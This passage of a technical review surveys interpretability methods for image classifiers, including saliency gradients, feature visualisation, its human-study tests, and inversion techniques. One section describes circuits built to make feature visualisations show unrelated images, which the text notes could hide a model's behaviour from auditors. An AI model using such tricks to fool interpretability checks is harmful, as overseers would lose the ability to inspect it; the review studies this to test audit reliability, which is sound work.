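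DAT also produces counterfactuals, which are images altered just enough to change the classifier's prediction. It does this without an outside generator to fill in detail. At about 89% confidence in the new class, its altered CIFAR-10 images had an FID of 25.53, compared with 43.18 for an earlier robust classifier.

But DAT doesn't learn a density, as Yin and colleagues say. In the ideal case, its training makes the exponentials of the logits sum to exactly 1 on every real picture. Softmax then divides by 1, so each logit equals the log-probability of its class, and the implied p(x) is the same for every real picture, common or rare. The samples still vary because the search starts from different photographs and stops after a limited number of steps, but nothing guarantees that they appear in the right proportions.

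### The same predictions with different gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret object to reading logit gradients as explanations at all. Take any function g(x) of the picture and add it to every logit. The factor exp(g(x)) then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of softmax and cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(f_i(x) + g(x))}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x) + g(x))} = \frac{\exp(f_i(x))}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x))}$$

Every probability stays the same for every possible input, while each logit gradient changes by ∇g(x), which can be anything.

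Suppose the input is a single number x and the two logits are (2x, 0). At x = 1, the first class has a probability of 88%. Adding g(x) = −10x to both logits gives (−8x, −10x). The difference between them is still 2x, so the probability of the first class is still 88% at x = 1 and still rises with x. But the gradient of the first logit changes from 2 to −8. A saliency map based on this gradient would therefore show x as evidence for the class in the first network and against it in the second, even though both networks give the same class probabilities for every x.

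The implied density changes just as drastically. If x runs from −1 to 1, the first network makes x = 1 about 55 times as probable as x = −1 within the first class. For the second network, x = −1 is about 9 million times as probable as x = 1, so a Langevin sampler would end up at the opposite end. We can even choose the density in advance. For any positive density q(x), the choice

$$g(x) = \log q(x) - \log \sum_j \exp(f_j(x))$$

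makes the implied p(x) equal to q(x) without altering a single prediction. The predictions of a classifier therefore carry no information about its implied p(x).

Scrambling the weights would not reveal this. The network also uses its weights to compute g, so scrambling them changes the map, and plain logit gradients pass the test. A map can therefore pass without depending on anything that affects the answer.

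The argument shows only what is possible. Real networks don't have an arbitrary g added to their logits, and their logit gradients often highlight sensible parts of a picture. Still, the shared part of the logits can vary with the input, as it did with the photograph's brightness in the robust ResNet that Teterwak and colleagues inverted. JEM is a special case because its training depends on p(x), so adding an arbitrary g would normally make the training objective worse.

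### Does a better density make better maps?

Srinivas and Fleuret then asked why logit gradients look sensible at all when they are free to be anything. They suspected that the implied density of ordinary classifiers happens to be roughly right, and tested this by making it better or worse. Their tool was score matching, which fits the gradient of a log-density to that of the data without needing Z. They added it to the classification loss ℓ_i for the correct class i:

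$$\ell_i(x) + \lambda \left( h(x) + \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \nabla_x f_i(x) \rVert^2 + \mu\, h(x)^2 \right), \qquad h(x) = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}_v\left[f_i(x+v) - f_i(x)\right]$$

Here v is random noise of standard deviation σ, and λ and μ are small constants. The term h(x) is low when adding noise reduces the logit, as should happen if real pictures are more probable than noisy ones. The next term favours a small gradient at real pictures, so together the two terms place real pictures near smooth local maxima of the logit. The last term keeps h from going to minus infinity.

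The experiment compared four ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100. One was trained with no extra loss term, one with score matching, one with a term that pushed h(x) in the opposite direction ("anti-score-matching"), and one with only a penalty on the size of the gradient. Images were generated from each model by gradient ascent on its logits, starting from random inputs, and a separate classifier was used to measure how often the intended class was recognisable.

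| Training | Accuracy | Generated pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty only | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The ordinary network gave noisy pictures a higher density than real ones, so its implied density is not very good even close to the data. Saliency maps from the networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty looked clearer, and those from the anti-score-matched network were the noisiest. The clearer maps also did better in a deletion test, which replaces the pixels ranked least important and measures how much accuracy the network keeps.

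A better density and better-looking maps seem to occur together, but the experiment doesn't show that the density improves the maps. The gradient penalty is one part of score matching, and by itself it gave more recognisable pictures with a smaller loss of accuracy, so smoothness alone might explain the result.

In the deletion test, a robust network might simply tolerate deletions better, so Srinivas and Fleuret also used each network's maps to choose which pixels to delete for the ordinary network. Maps from the two smoother networks worked better than the ordinary network's own, and they count this as evidence that those maps are more explanatory. But a map that works on a network it didn't come from probably shows where the object is in the photograph, which is useful for deleting background but is little evidence of how that network decides.

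Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. They recommend measuring how deleting pixels affects probabilities or accuracy rather than logits, since a change in a logit can come entirely from g.

### Gradients of log-probabilities

An obvious reply is to differentiate the log-probability of the class instead of its logit:

$$\nabla_x \log p(y=i \mid x) = \nabla_x f_i(x) - \sum_j p(y=j \mid x)\, \nabla_x f_j(x)$$

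Adding g to every logit adds ∇g to the first term and, because the probabilities sum to one, also adds ∇g to the second, so the two additions cancel. In the example, both classes have probability 1/2 at x = 0, and the gradient is 2 − 1 = 1 with the original logits and −8 − (−9) = 1 with the shifted ones. The reply works, and this gradient is the better one for explaining why a picture got one label and not another.

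What it gives up is the density. By Bayes' rule, the same gradient is

$$\nabla_x \log p(y=i \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y=i) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

Features that make a picture more probable under every class equally contribute nothing to the gradient of a class's log-probability. Suppose a network has only the classes "dog" and "cat", and making a picture look furrier raises both logits equally. The gradient along that change is then zero. This correctly describes the choice between the two classes, but it no longer shows that dogs have fur. Using log-probabilities as logits is equivalent to choosing the g that makes the implied p(x) constant, and DAT also leads to a constant p(x) in theory. A sampler that follows this gradient moves toward pictures that the network classifies with high confidence, with no preference for natural ones.

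Zhu and colleagues compared the gradients of the logit and the log-probability on a robust classifier. Sampling with the logit gradient produced better-looking pictures of ships, though the paper shows only ten of each kind. The log-probability gradient still produced recognisable ships, so in a robust classifier the comparison between classes is enough to produce a good deal of visual structure.

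Log-probability gradients also shrink as the classifier becomes confident. In the example the gradient is 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first class, so at x = 5 it is only about 0.00009, and small irregularities in the network can swamp it. This may partly explain why *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that gradients of softmax outputs didn't give good maps, although it mentions this only in a footnote and without figures. It instead proposes comparing the maps for all the labels and blanking out irrelevant pixels. A simpler remedy is to take the gradient of the difference between two logits, which shows what favours one class over the other. In the example this gradient is 2 everywhere, with or without g.

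Srinivas and Fleuret also object to log-probability gradients. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple, 0.001 × sin(10,000x), to the loss changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by up to 10. This objection is weaker than the shift, because the ripple is really in the output and the gradient describes it correctly, though only over a distance too small to matter. Averaging the gradient over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, also largely removes the ripple, but it cannot remove g from a logit gradient.

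## Feature visualisation and the tests of its reliability

A feature visualisation is an image made by following the gradient of a logit for hundreds of steps, usually starting from random noise. The procedure works just as well for any unit inside the network, such as a single neuron or a channel (one feature map, averaged over its positions). Researchers use these images to work out what the unit detects.

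### Maximising one unit

The basic method is called activation maximisation. If s(x) is the unit's activation for a picture x, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the goal and the update as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x s(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x}$$

where η is the step size. The search stops at a local maximum, so different starting pictures can lead to different results. Without further restrictions, these results usually look like noise. In practice, researchers therefore maximise something closer to

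$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[s(\tau(x))\right] - \lambda R(x)$$

R(x) penalises unnatural pictures, for instance by their total variation. The transformation τ shifts the picture by a few pixels (jitter), rotates it or rescales it, with new random values at every step. To see why jitter helps, suppose a fine checkerboard raises the activation by 10 when its white squares fall on certain pixels and lowers it by 10 when shifted one pixel sideways. Its average effect under jitter is zero, so a broad shape that adds 3 wherever it lies raises the average activation more.

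Another way to suppress noise is to adjust an image's frequencies instead of its pixels. Any picture is a sum of waves, from broad gradients to pixel-fine ripples, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). A popular method that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017 adjusts these waves and amplifies the broad ones. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that this fails on modern networks however many transformations one adds. In its images for a vision transformer, the fine waves were much stronger than in natural photographs. Their method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases, which matter most for human recognition.

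Inverting one of AlexNet's 4,096-number layers means finding an image that matches all 4,096 values a photograph produced. Activation maximisation instead makes one value as high as possible and leaves the other 4,095 free, so there is no correct value to compare the result with in a re-encoding check.

### Searching inside an image generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced most of the handwritten restrictions with a learned one. They took the 2016 decoder of Dosovitskiy and Brox, which turns FC6 representations into realistic pictures, and used it as a generator G. With the weights of both networks fixed, they searched for a code y that makes the generator produce a strongly activating picture:

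$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \; s(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert, \qquad \lambda = 0.005$$

The gradient passes from the unit back through the picture and the generator to the code. The method also keeps each number in the code within a range based on its values for real photographs.

The pictures looked almost real, but it was unclear whether their realism reflected what the unit had learned. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. For the first classifier's copies, they cut each picture into quarters and shuffled them. For the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the pictures. Visualisations of the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, although the generator had learned only from normal photographs. The units therefore determine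 a good deal of the pictures' overall structure and colour.

The test is less informative about things that normally occur together. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a visualisation of the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. But a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns could add the grass by itself, just as the 2015 decoders coloured grass green. Fel and colleagues avoid learned generators because it is hard to separate what the generator contributes from what the classifier contributes.

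Choosing which pictures to publish is also a problem. Nguyen and colleagues picked the search settings that gave the best-looking results, and found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its visualisation was. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which uses a network that predicts brain responses, similarly reports that for a brain area known to respond to faces, the clearest face was not the picture with the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing representative pictures by eye. This is reasonable for illustrating a known result but risky for discovering a new one, because the person choosing will tend to prefer what they expect to see.

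### A circuit that changes only the visualisation

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with how they process photographs. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. Add a detector z that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a picture from a visualisation search. Three more units then compute

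$$B = \max(0,\, D - kz), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F - k(1 - z)), \qquad A = B + C$$

where k is a constant larger than D or F ever gets.

Suppose D = 5, F = 8 and k = 100. For a photograph, B is 0 and C is 8, so A equals F. For a picture from the search, B is 5 and C is 0, so A equals D. The new unit A therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but its visualisation shows a doughnut because the gradient reaches the picture only through D.

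Visualisations are easy for the detector to recognise because the search begins with noise and never produces anything like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on ImageNet and 472,500 snapshots from visualisation searches, and it classified 99.49% of new pictures correctly. By copying the circuit for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, they could rearrange the visualisations as they liked, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. When they replaced D with a filter that stored the Mona Lisa, the visualisation showed the Mona Lisa.

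Geirhos and colleagues' second method needs no detector. Visualisations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the method adds units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

Someone could use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor who relies on visualisations. Adversarial training offers little protection, since the detector trained on Inception-V1 was still right 99.19% of the time when the visualisations came from a robust ResNet-50. But Geirhos and colleagues present the circuits mainly as a proof of concept and don't show that ordinary training produces anything similar.

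### How an ordinary network processes visualisations

Geirhos and colleagues also tested feature visualisation on an unmodified Inception-V1. If a visualisation of the "cat" logit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before that logit as photographs of cats do. They chose ten classes, made ten visualisations of each, and computed the rank correlation between the activations for a visualisation and for photographs of the same class. They then rescaled the results at each layer so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs from the same class and 0 is the typical similarity between two from different classes.

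In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, which means that, by this measure, a visualisation of a cat had no more in common with cat photographs than a photograph of a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a drawing can have unusual colours and textures and still show a cat, but the difference extended into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

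This is good evidence that the network reaches a high "cat" logit in an unusual way. The correlation may exaggerate the difference, though, because it compares activations position by position. A visualisation that repeats a cat's eye all over the picture could activate the same channels as a natural image of a cat, but at different positions. The test also covers only one visualisation method on one network's logits, so it doesn't show that feature visualisation in general cannot explain how networks process natural images.

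### What the highest point leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what anyone could infer from a perfect visualisation. Suppose it gives the exact inputs at which a unit's activation f is lowest and highest, together with both values. A person then uses some rule to predict f(x) for every other input. Always guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that for broad families of functions no rule can guarantee anything better. For any f in the family and any rule, there is another function f′ in the same family with the same visualisation for which

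$$\max_x \left| f'(x) - \text{prediction}(x) \right| \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof needs only two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1. Both are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. One stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1, while the other climbs steadily to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 their values are 0 and 1, so any single prediction for both is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Both functions consist of straight pieces, never decrease and are easy for a neural network to compute, so assuming any of these properties doesn't reduce this error. The prediction rule also can't guarantee a correct answer about whether a function's value is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

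Stronger assumptions about the function help surprisingly little. For convex functions, the guaranteed minimum error is still a quarter of the range, and a known limit on how steep the function can be helps only if the limit is low. Among the families studied, prediction is always exact only for constants and straight lines in one variable. It can fail even for a linear function of two variables. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the units 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their minimum at (0,0) and their maximum at (1,1), but a picture with only the first pixel at full brightness gives 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other.

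The theorem describes the worst case over all inputs, including static that no camera would produce. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how often trained networks contain such misleading functions, and leave this as an open problem. Experiments are needed to determine how well visualisations work in practice.

### Can people predict activations?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature map in Inception-V1 and nine that activated it least. The pictures were either all visualisations or all photographs. Participants then had to say which of two new photographs strongly activated the feature map.

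A later experiment tested the argument that visualisations isolate the cause of an activation. Photographs of dogs can't easily show whether a unit responds to the eyes or the whole face, because the two appear together, but a visualisation might. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked 323 online participants and two of the researchers which version activated the unit more. The table gives the online participants' accuracy, and random guessing would score 50% in every row.

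| Experiment | Participants | With visualisations | With photographs | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first | 10 | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second | 23 | 72% | 91% | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered patches | 50 per condition | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Visualisations clearly help, but photographs help more in the first task and about as much in the second. The questions in the first task were also about photographs, which might have given photographs an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural pictures, which seems right. Experts did no better than lay participants, and using feature maps selected as easy to interpret made no significant difference.

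*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. Photographs helped participants more than visualisations did for every network. Visualisations of a robust ResNet-50 worked better than those of an ordinary one, but not as well as photographs. The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two networks by drawing the test photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of from the most extreme activations. Accuracy with visualisations fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. Evidently, extreme examples of either kind don't reliably show people what a unit responds to less strongly.

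In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and Goetschalckx (2026) tested whether people could predict where in a new picture a feature would be active, and whether they could describe the feature accurately. Across 13,400 responses from 377 participants, features from the newer networks DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP were consistently harder to interpret than those of supervised transformers of similar size.

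The theorem is consistent with people's above-chance scores, because a person's guesses can still suit the particular units in the test. Geirhos and colleagues also say that their argument extends to sets of strongly activating photographs. People nevertheless reached 92% accuracy with photographs in the first experiment, so we can infer little about how useful a method is from its lack of a guarantee.

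### Visualising features of diffusion models

Recent work has mostly moved from single neurons to features found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each feature responds to only one. *SALVE* (2025), for example, applies ordinary activation maximisation to such features, with random transformations and penalties on pixel magnitude and total variation.

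In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) extended feature visualisation to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They optimise a clean compressed picture, optionally adding the amount of noise the network expects at the chosen denoising step. Because the same feature can play different roles early and late in denoising, they visualise it separately at up to three steps where it is most active. They also penalise compressed values outside the range the decoder can handle, because such values produce oversaturated pictures.

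Visualisations of one ordinary channel mixed eyes, paws and fur, while those of the sparse features were much clearer. One showed strokes running from top left to bottom right, and the training pictures that activated this feature shared only a composition along that diagonal. Without the visualisation, the feature would have been hard to interpret from those pictures.

These results warrant caution. The diagonal feature's activation reached 10.6, compared with a normal maximum of 3 to 4, and Geirhos and colleagues exploited this kind of gap. The search starts from a picture that the model generates while the feature is artificially amplified, and without this starting picture it produced only noise. For a feature that seems to represent human figures, the starting pictures were mostly a uniform grey-blue, so the figures probably came from the search, but the diagonal feature's starting pictures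 already contained strokes. Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose their settings by eye and evaluated the results without a controlled experiment.

### From one maximum to a distribution

Diffusion models can also serve as the prior for visualising another network. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a single maximum is a poor summary of a feature, and instead sample from

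$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Here p(x) is the natural-image prior, and β sets how strongly the samples favour high activation. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from p(x).

In the two-pixel example, let s be the total brightness and choose β so that each extra unit of brightness doubles a picture's weight. Activation maximisation always gives (3,3). Only 28% of samples from q(x) are (3,3), and their average total brightness is about 4.5, so the samples also show that the unit responds to many combinations of the two pixels.

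Zhou and colleagues tried this on 100 features of a DINOv3 network. Four people rated how clearly each set of four pictures conveyed a shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO. This is a large improvement, but the raters didn't have to predict any activations, and the study didn't compare the pictures with real photographs, which had outperformed visualisations in the earlier experiments. The researchers also note that a natural-image prior can hide unnatural patterns that the network responds to.

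*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) comes closer to inversion by matching the activations of real photographs at several layers instead of maximising one unit. It sorts each channel's activations before comparing them, so the picture must have the right number of high and low values but can arrange them differently. ResNet-50 gave the intended label to 99.9% of VITAL's class pictures, compared with 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, which was not used to make VITAL's pictures, recognised 66.6% of them, close to its 69.1% for real photographs.

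In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures were also much easier to interpret. Some of this clarity must come from the reference photographs. If most photographs of a bird include grass, matching their activations will tend to produce grass even if the bird unit does not respond to it. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting activations by their estimated relevance to the unit.

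### Do the same objections apply to inversion?

A pixel search for a matching representation can be fooled in the same way. The proof behind the doughnut circuit applies to any search whose pictures never overlap with natural ones. Suppose someone builds the circuit for every unit in a layer. A photograph then produces its target h through the normal units F, while the search's pictures pass through the substitute units D. If D can produce h, the search may return a picture that matches h through D. The re-encoding check would confirm the match, because the detector would send the reconstruction through D again. The reconstruction would therefore reflect D, which plays no part in processing photographs.

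Squared-error decoders, PixelCNN++ and RCDM avoid this problem during training because they learn only from photographs and the representations those photographs produce. Even good reconstructions from these methods could still fail a re-encoding check in such a network if the detector misclassified them as search pictures.

In an unmodified network, inversion has one clear advantage over feature visualisation, because an exact match at one layer carries over to every later layer, whereas maximising a single unit leaves the rest of its layer unconstrained. Earlier layers need not match, however. The pictures that Engstrom and colleagues got from a standard classifier reached the target's representation but still looked like the starting photograph, so their activations in the first layers must have been close to those for that photograph and not the target.

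An odd route through the earlier layers weakens any claim that the reconstruction shows how the classifier got from the photograph to h, but not the conclusion that the layer treats the two pictures alike. A useful test would be to run the photograph and the reconstruction through the network and measure their similarity at every earlier layer, as Geirhos and colleagues did for visualisations.

Forcing the earlier layers to match is not a good solution, because a search that has to reproduce the first layer's activations will return nearly the original photograph and no longer show what the later layer discards.

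## Whether the classifier uses the information that can be reconstructed

The later layers of a classifier can ignore part of what they receive. A reconstruction may therefore correctly show that a layer contains the background colour, even though that colour has no effect on the classifier's answer.

Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, gives a small example of this. Let b describe the background of a photograph and f the foreground. Two units mix these numbers, and the logit is a weighted sum of the units:

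$$h_1 = 10b + f, \qquad h_2 = -b + f, \qquad \text{logit} = \tfrac{1}{11} h_1 + \tfrac{10}{11} h_2 = f$$

If b = 3 and f = 2, the units have the values 32 and −1, and anyone can recover b from them as (32 + 1)/11 = 3. If b rises to 5, the units change to 52 and −3, but the logit is still 2. The background can't affect the logit, even though it dominates the first unit and both units have positive output weights.

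Inverting the logit as well would reveal this, because b cannot be recovered from f. The comparison is less conclusive in a real classifier. AlexNet's logits preserved the colour of an apple even without the five largest scores, so a detail can reach the logits without deciding the label. Testing whether a classifier uses a detail requires changing that detail, in the picture or in the representation, and seeing whether the answer changes.

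### Training a decoder to keep the label

ClaDec, short for classifier-decoder, is an early attempt to tie reconstructions to the classifier's task. Schneider and Vlachos introduced it in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (2020). They train a decoder on one layer of a fixed classifier and compare the decoder's reconstructions with those of a reference autoencoder.

Dosovitskiy and Brox had used the same control for AlexNet, but ClaDec shows users the comparison as part of the explanation. For example, if a shirt's fine pattern is missing from the classifier's reconstruction but not from the control, the user can infer that the classifier probably discarded the pattern.

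This still concerns only what the layer contains. Schneider and Vlachos therefore offer a second version, which also passes the reconstruction x̂ through the classifier and adds the resulting classification loss ℓ:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\, \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \ell(\hat{x})$$

With α = 0 this is the ordinary squared-error decoder, whose loss rises little when it blurs a detail of ten pixels, even if the label depends on that detail. A larger α penalizes that mistake more. But as α approaches 1, almost nothing in the loss keeps the picture readable, and the decoder can lower its loss with faint patterns that affect the classifier but mean nothing to a person. Schneider and Vlachos present α as setting the trade-off between fidelity to the classifier and readability.

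They report that reconstructions from a classifier's layers contain more of the information relevant to classification than an ordinary autoencoder's do. This would be expected if training favours such information. The result doesn't show which visible details affected a particular answer. Whether a reconstruction keeps its label is also a weak test, as the pictures generated from class names alone showed.

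### Combining a reconstruction with Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, shows which regions of a picture count towards a class. It uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where A_k(u,v) is the activation of channel k at position (u,v). It averages the gradient of the class's logit f_i over all Z positions to get one weight per channel, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

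$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial A_k(u,v)}, \qquad M(u,v) = \max\left(0,\; \sum_k a_k A_k(u,v)\right)$$

Suppose two channels have weights 2 and −4. Where their activations are 3 and 1, the map has the value 6 − 4 = 2. Where they are 1 and 2, the sum is 2 − 8 = −6, and the map has the value 0 because negative sums are set to zero. The map is often only 7 by 7 values, so the software enlarges it and lays it over the photograph.

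Such a map shows where the evidence for a class lies but not what the network detected there. If a network classifies a cat as a dog, the map may cover the cat perfectly without explaining the mistake. *Perception Visualization* (Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi, 2022) therefore combines the map with a reconstruction from the network's features. In its user study, people understood and predicted the network's decisions better with these visualisations.

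The benefit is plausible for errors in particular, because a cat that looks like a dog in the reconstruction suggests why the network chose the wrong label. But a reconstruction may not show the error. When Teterwak and colleagues inverted the logits of misclassified photographs, the true object was usually still recognisable. A decoder may also make an ambiguous object look more like a typical member of some class, which could help people guess the label without showing them what led the network to choose it.

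### A picture for every channel

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, also combines channels according to their weights, but makes a full-sized picture for each channel instead of a coarse map. The method runs a photograph through the network, keeps the activations of one channel in a late layer and sets the layer's other channels to zero. It then sends these activations backwards through the network as if they were a gradient.

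The raw result is mostly fine-grained noise. To reduce this noise, a small correction step at the input and at the boundaries between the network's stages subtracts each map's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Training adjusts only these scales and offsets, so that a weighted sum of channel pictures resembles the original photograph. The method doesn't use search or a handwritten image prior.

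In four convolutional networks, the pictures from single late channels showed the whole scene, differing in texture, colour and emphasis. Shu multiplied each channel's picture by its output weight for the chosen class and added up the results. For ConvNeXt on photographs of birds, 42.5% of the energy (the sum of squared pixel values) in the sum over channels with positive weights fell on the bird. The share was the same for channels with negative weights, and it rose to 72.2% when both groups were added together. The animals fill roughly 40% to 55% of the pictures in the test sets, so the energy from either group alone is concentrated on the bird only slightly, if at all.

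Shu's explanation is that each channel's picture V_i contains some amount c_i of a shared scene B, plus a remainder δ_i of its own. With output weights w_i, the sum is

$$\sum_i w_i V_i = B \sum_i w_i c_i + \sum_i w_i \delta_i$$

If positive and negative weights make Σw_i c_i nearly zero, the shared scene cancels out, leaving the remainders. For example, one channel might show the scene with a stronger beak and another the scene with a stronger branch. Subtracting the second from the first removes the scene and leaves the difference between beak and branch. Shu calls this destructive interference. It resembles the two-unit example, in which each unit contains the background but their weighted sum doesn't.

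In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, however, the full sum put no larger share of its energy on the animal than the two groups did.

### How much comes from the photograph

A single late channel probably does not contain the whole scene. The backward pass uses the network's derivatives at the original photograph, and these can contain details that the channel's activations do not.

In the November 2026 study, Shu gives a counterexample to reading the pictures literally. Let the representation of a two-pixel picture be its length:

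$$h = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$$

The pictures (1,2) and (2,1) both have the representation h = √5, so h does not distinguish them. The backward pass still reconstructs each picture exactly. The derivative of h at (1,2) is (1,2)/√5, and multiplying it by h gives (1,2). The same calculation at (2,1) gives (2,1).

Resemblance to the original photograph is much weaker evidence in adjoint inversion than in the earlier methods. Those methods search for a preimage using only the target representation, so they can't copy detail from the photograph.

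In Shu's controls, untrained correction steps spread the energy of each channel's picture almost as widely as trained ones (0.869 against 0.894, where 1 is perfectly even), but the pictures hardly resembled the photographs. They scored 0.014 on the structural similarity index, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.378 after training. So the wide spread comes largely from the method, but producing a recognisable scene requires training.

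That training may encourage every channel to show the whole scene, because each step draws eight channels at random and uses them to rebuild the entire photograph. When Shu added a weak penalty for spreading energy out, the spread fell to 0.739 and the similarity score rose to 0.472. The classifier was the same, so how much of the scene a channel seems to carry depends partly on how the correction steps are trained.

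### Testing the pictures by removing pixels and channels

Removing pixels gives more direct evidence. Shu used the class pictures as saliency maps, deleted the highest-ranked pixels first and measured how quickly the class probability fell. On the bird photographs, the area under the resulting curve was 0.164, compared with 0.409 for the best of three methods from the Grad-CAM family (lower is better). The signed sum therefore identifies pixels that affect the answer. It overlaps less with the bird's outline than Score-CAM, one of those three methods, does (0.319 against 0.576).

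In another test, Shu removed channels. Shu marked the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat, ranked the channels by the share of each channel's picture energy that fell on the tail, and used that ranking to set the order of removal for every Birman in the test set. The table shows the average probability of the correct breed.

| Channels removed | Tail channels first | Random order | Tail channels last |
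|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The ranking evidently picks out channels that matter for recognising Birmans, and it transfers from one photograph to others. It is less clear that these channels represent the tail, because a ranking based on the head or the whole cat might have worked just as well. The experiment also covers only one region of one breed.

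### Estimating the activations on the way back

Source-grounded inversion, which Shu proposed as an alternative to preimage search, replaces the learned scales with matrices from a regression. For thousands of calibration photographs, one records the true activation h at a boundary in the network and the signal r that backpropagation delivers there. The matrix that best predicts h from r is

$$G = \mathbb{E}[h r^*] \left( \mathbb{E}[r r^*] + \lambda I \right)^{-1}$$

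where r* is the conjugate transpose of r and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Engineers know this as a Wiener filter. The method fits a separate matrix for each spatial frequency.

A second regression corrects some of the remaining error. It carries the estimate forward using the network's local derivatives, compares the result with the next layer's state and sends the difference back. The method repeats these steps at each boundary until it reaches the pixels. After calibration, the same matrices work for new photographs, layers and channels.

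On 16 photographs, Shu compared this with a pixel search that ran for 2,000 steps from each of three starting points. The table gives the cosine similarities.

| Comparison | Pixel search | Source-grounded inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoded features and target | 0.958 | – |
| Reconstruction and original pixels | 0.035 | 0.939 |

Shu warns that this isn't a matched comparison, because only the source-grounded method uses derivatives from the original photograph. The preimage search found pictures that a ResNet-18 treats much like the original, as such searches are meant to do. The source-grounded method traced the selected feature back through one particular computation.

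For a ResNet-50, the similarity to the original pixels stayed between 0.928 and 0.945 at all four depths tested. Decoders get worse with depth, so much of the detail here probably comes from the derivatives. The selected feature still affects the picture, since a target of zero gives an empty picture and different channels give different pictures. But when Shu took the derivatives from another photograph, the result changed to follow the network's computation on that photograph.

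A test on the vision transformer ViT-B/32 distinguishes unusually clearly between the information a network contains and the information its classifier uses. The network has one vector for each of the image's 49 patches and a separate vector that the final classifier takes as input. Shu inverted every patch vector at three depths for 128 photographs. At layer 2, 41.7% of the reconstructed picture's magnitude fell on the patch being inverted. By layer 14, only 6.5% did, so the reconstructions had spread over most of the image.

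Shu then set the patch vectors to zero one at a time. At layer 8, removing the patches with the highest gradient-based scores weakened the network's prediction more than removing random patches did. At layer 14, removing any one patch had no effect, because the classifier uses only the separate vector and no later layer transfers information from the patches to it. Detailed images can still be reconstructed from the patch vectors at layer 14, even though that detail cannot affect the label.

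### Measuring cancellation without inversion

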